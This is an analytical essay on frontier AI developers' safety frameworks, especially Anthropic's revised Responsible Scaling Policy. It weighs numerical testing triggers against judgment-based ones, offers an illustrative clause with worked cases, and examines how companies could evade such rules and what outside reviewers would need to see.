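The first reason Anthropic gave was that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests alone could not show that the risk was high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish.

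Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards Anthropic's old policy required for the most capable models. It cited RAND's view that the highest security level on its scale is "currently not possible".

These reasons support softening a capability threshold or its safeguards much more strongly than they support taking a number out of a trigger. A trigger only obliges a developer to run tests, and those can begin before anyone has settled whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic's announcement gives no separate reason for dropping the fourfold rule.

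But specific wording has also caused Anthropic trouble in its testing rules. In 2024 its staff replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks named in the policy with tests they considered better. The company had to list this as a shortfall because, on one reading, the policy required a formal amendment first.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have committed the company to very costly safeguards or a pause. They disliked the rewritten policy at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and an escape clause in the old policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead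 without equivalent ones. They think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is much harsher. He argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new text is a plan rather than a set of commitments. The effective-compute checkpoints are gone, and the policy doesn't require testing to be complete before a release. Anthropic asks developers to make a "strong argument" for safety, but it decides whether its own argument is strong. Mowshowitz thinks three to six months is a long time between Risk Reports for a company that releases a model every two months, though he accepts that the separate analyses of new models fill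 part of the gap.

When capabilities jump at the same training compute, the lack of checkpoints matters more than the lack of a pause, because a company cannot decide whether to pause until it knows that the jump has happened.

### How firm the written promises are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, whose policy still contained the fourfold rule when the study appeared in December 2025. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal without waiting for better science.

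The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. Unless a company publishes a change log with reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from an unjustified one. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision.

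The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may test more often than its framework requires. But the wording has legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A precise number makes a violation easy to prove, so the law may encourage companies to write vague commitments unless regulators require precision.

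### What each approach gets wrong

In 2024, Anthropic reported that its evaluations were three days late. It could do so only because its policy set a limit of three months. If it had promised only to test "routinely", nobody could have shown that the evaluations were late.

However, a numerical trigger can miss capability gains if it uses the wrong measure. A developer whose trigger used loss alone could have followed its rule perfectly and missed the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

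Companies have sometimes used their judgement to hold back when no numerical threshold required it, as when OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains no numerical threshold that would have required the pause. Earlier that month, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's Swedish article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The company was then about to sell shares to the public, an awkward time to draw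 attention to new risks.

The people who made these decisions could have decided the other way. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges a tension in Anthropic's position, since a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Even if that is so, outsiders cannot use that record to predict what the company will do the next time a test would delay an important release.

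A rule can combine the two approaches. Numbers should determine when testing starts, because a mistake there does little harm and outsiders can check the date, but people should decide what the results mean. They should also be free to order a test early, but not to cancel one triggered by the numbers.

### An illustrative clause

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample wording for developers that follow the EU Code of Practice. It suggests light tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, before new teams or tools gain access to the model, and when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks. Any material change in capability leads to a full assessment. These triggers would catch most jumps in capability, but METR presents them as examples, so a developer that copied the text could still choose among them.

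The clause below is an illustration written for this reference, and no company has adopted it. It adds to the tests a developer runs before release. In the clause, "reference model" means the last model or checkpoint to complete a full evaluation. "Large run" means any training run, including reinforcement learning, that will use at least a tenth of the reference model's training compute.

> Under the new-method review, before a large run with a changed recipe, the developer will forecast the compute multiplier of the whole recipe, relative to the reference model's recipe, at the planned scale. If the upper end of the forecast is 2 or more, the framework officer must approve the run in writing. If it is 4 or more, the developer will also start a full evaluation when the new model reaches twice the reference model's effective compute. If it is 6 or more, the developer will also put the next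 level of safeguards in place before the run. Under the growth trigger, the developer will start a full evaluation when a model reaches four times the reference model's effective compute. It will estimate effective compute from loss on a fixed text and from a capability index, counting 6 index points as a fourfold rise, and use the higher estimate. Under the surprise trigger, the developer will start a full evaluation if loss implies a multiplier at least twice the upper end of the forecast, or if a light test gives an index score at least 4 points above the forecast. If the model is still below twice the reference model's effective compute, the evaluation will start when it reaches that level. Under the calendar backstop, the developer will start a full evaluation of its most capable model within six months of the start of the last full evaluation. The developer will decide on safeguards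 within 30 days of starting a full evaluation, and will not widen access to the model before that decision. If the model reaches six times the reference model's effective compute before the decision, the developer will pause its training. A trigger that fires during a full evaluation does not require a second one.

The next table names the people and records behind each trigger.

| Trigger | Measure and number | Who decides | Deadline | Record |
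|---|---|---|---|---|
| New-method review | Forecast multiplier of 2, 4 or 6 | Framework officer, after a researcher from another team refits the curves | Before the run starts | All trials, the fitted curves, the dated forecast and the approval |
| Growth trigger | Four times the reference model's effective compute | Framework officer decides on safeguards but cannot waive the test | 30 days from the start of the evaluation | Every estimate, with its date and the data behind it |
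| Surprise trigger | Twice the forecast multiplier, or 4 index points above forecast | Head of evaluations, who can dismiss an alarm only if a repeat test fails to confirm it | Three days for the repeat test, then as above | Both sets of scores and the transcripts |
| Calendar backstop | Six months | The board, which can grant one extension of up to 30 days | As above | Published start and decision dates, with the reason for any extension |

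The figures of 2, 4 and 6 are OpenAI's and Anthropic's old triggers and safety margin. The index figures are rougher, and a developer should recalculate them from its own models each year. The clause uses raw training compute only to decide which runs are large, because raw compute doesn't capture gains in compute efficiency. According to a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, those gains appear to make up a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

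### Five cases

The reference model in these cases took 10^26 FLOP to train, and its full evaluation began 60 days before the next run. In every case except the post-training one, the developer pretrains a new model with the same compute over 100 days.

| Gain | Upper end of forecast | What starts the full evaluation | Start | Decision due | Pause in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold at all scales | 3.5 | Calendar backstop | About day 120 | Day 150 | None |
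| Tenfold at all scales | 12 | New-method review | Day 20 | Day 50 | None |
| 1.5-fold in trials, 24-fold at full scale | 1.9 | Surprise trigger | Day 13 | Day 43 | Up to 11 days, from day 32 |
| 12 index points from post-training, with unchanged loss | 1.6 | Surprise and growth triggers | Day 21 of reinforcement learning | Day 51 | Up to 23 days, from day 28 |
| Tenfold in virology only | 1.1 | Calendar backstop | About day 120 | Day 150 | None |

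With the threefold gain, the framework officer has to approve the run, but the model never reaches the growth trigger. Waiting for the scheduled evaluation is tolerable because the gain is well inside the sixfold margin. The old model remains the reference, so a further gain of only a third would start a full evaluation. If the developer releases the model before day 120, it runs the ordinary release tests first.

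Good trials reveal the tenfold gain before the run, so the developer strengthens its safeguards and books evaluators for day 20. By the decision on day 50, the model has five times the reference model's effective compute, just below the level at which training must pause. The day-20 checkpoint then becomes the new reference. The growth trigger fires again on day 80, when the model has four times that checkpoint's effective compute.

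The gain that grows with scale passes the new-method review because the engineers assumed the small multiplier in their trials would stay constant. But the loss after the first day of training implies a multiplier of about 9.5, five times the upper end of the forecast. Even if the estimate takes a week to confirm, the developer can have evaluators ready when the model reaches twice the reference level on day 13. With the growth trigger alone, the evaluation would start on day 23 and the pause could last 21 days. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its misalignment assessment.

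In the post-training case, the developer continues reinforcement learning on the reference model with a new method. It expects a gain of 2 index points over 40 days and gets 12. The gain doesn't show up in pretraining loss, but weekly light tests detect it. On day 21 the model is 6.3 points above its starting score and about 5 above the forecast, enough to fire both triggers. Noise in the scores could easily move that date by a week. The pause is long because the developer discovers the gain late, and more frequent testing could shorten it.

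The clause handles the virology case badly. Loss and the index score hardly change, so only the calendar trigger leads to a full evaluation, perhaps after staff have used the model for weeks. Adding a light test for each dangerous field to the surprise trigger would help, but it would also cause more false alarms. It would still miss any danger that nobody has written a test for. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

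### Ways around the clause

A developer can make a new model's gain look smaller by choosing a stronger baseline. Suppose the new model has 4.5 times the reference model's effective compute. If engineers retune the old method and make it 1.3 times as efficient, the measured gain falls to about 3.5 times and the growth trigger does not fire. Retuning is good practice for researchers who want to isolate the contribution of a new architecture, but a testing rule is meant to measure how far the new model has moved from the last one that evaluators examined. The developer should therefore store the reference model's recipe, loss curve and test text when the full evaluation ends, and leave them unchanged.

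A developer cannot avoid the review by splitting a change into several small ones, because the clause compares the whole recipe with the reference model's. But a developer could avoid it by dividing a large run into short ones, each under a tenth of the reference model's compute, so the rule should add up the compute from all the training that leads to the same model.

Companies can present a substantially new model as an update to an old one. METR's draft framework has a useful test for this. A developer may use a lighter process for a "similarly safe or safer" model only if, among other conditions, the model scores no higher than an already assessed one on relevant light benchmarks. The developer must also know of no difference, including in architecture, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. The same principle should apply to triggers, which should cover every new set of weights,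 whatever the company calls the product.

Forecasts are harder to manipulate because the clause uses them twice. A team that forecasts a small gain to avoid the review is more likely to set off the surprise alarm, and one that forecasts a large gain to avoid the alarm has to go through the review. The full evaluation is the weak point because each one resets the reference model. A developer could call a superficial evaluation full and be allowed another fourfold rise before the next. The framework needs a minimum standard for full evaluations, including how much effort evaluators put into drawing out the model's abilities.

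Ordinary revisions can also weaken the clause. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the board must approve changes, but the company can publish them on the day they take effect. A developer could relax a trigger just before a training run that would have set it off. A safer rule would apply stricter thresholds immediately, delay looser ones by 90 days, and never apply looser ones to runs already under way. The drawback is that a threshold that was too strict would cause unnecessary tests for another 90 days.

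A public history of changes to the trigger makes gradual weakening easier to see. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording, target date and outcome of the company's former safety goals. It shows, for example, that Anthropic completed a goal for internal testing of its safeguards in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target. A similar page for triggers would list each old number, the reason for changing it, and any test the developer missed or finished late.

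### What an outside reviewer would need to see

To check the clause, a reviewer needs the raw material, including the logs of every trial, the stored baseline, forecasts with dates that the developer cannot alter, and the scores and transcripts from light tests. Under METR's draft, the developer should also tell evaluators whether the model's abilities match what scaling laws predicted, whether any undisclosed innovation substantially affects dangerous capabilities, and whether any training might have silently reduced those capabilities. The reviewer also needs a version of the model without its safeguards to repeat some of the tests.

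The most important document is a complete list of large runs, because a reviewer cannot assess an unreported run. The reviewer can check the list against the company's total chip use. If the chips did 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training in a quarter and the reported runs add up to 2 × 10^26, the company has to explain the difference. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish figures on how they allocate compute, which would let outsiders do a rough version of this check.

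Existing arrangements for outside review are narrower or slower than the clause requires. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. A capability jump confined to biology would not automatically require a review, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask for one. A third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but a company can train and release several models between checks.

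Reviewers who work inside a company could check within days whether a trigger has been met. Amodei proposes that the law require such embedded evaluators, and says Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. Anthropic plans to give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. Until a law requires the arrangement, Anthropic can choose the reviewers and end their access.

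A reviewer who has access to evidence may still be unable to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

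The same conflict would arise with a new architecture, since the records that prove the size of the gain may also reveal how to reproduce it. A reviewer could keep the method secret and still publish when each trigger fired, when the developer finished testing, and whether an independent calculation gave a similar multiplier. Before the review begins, the agreement should guarantee the reviewer's right to publish those facts, because a developer has the most reason to withhold them when a test is late.
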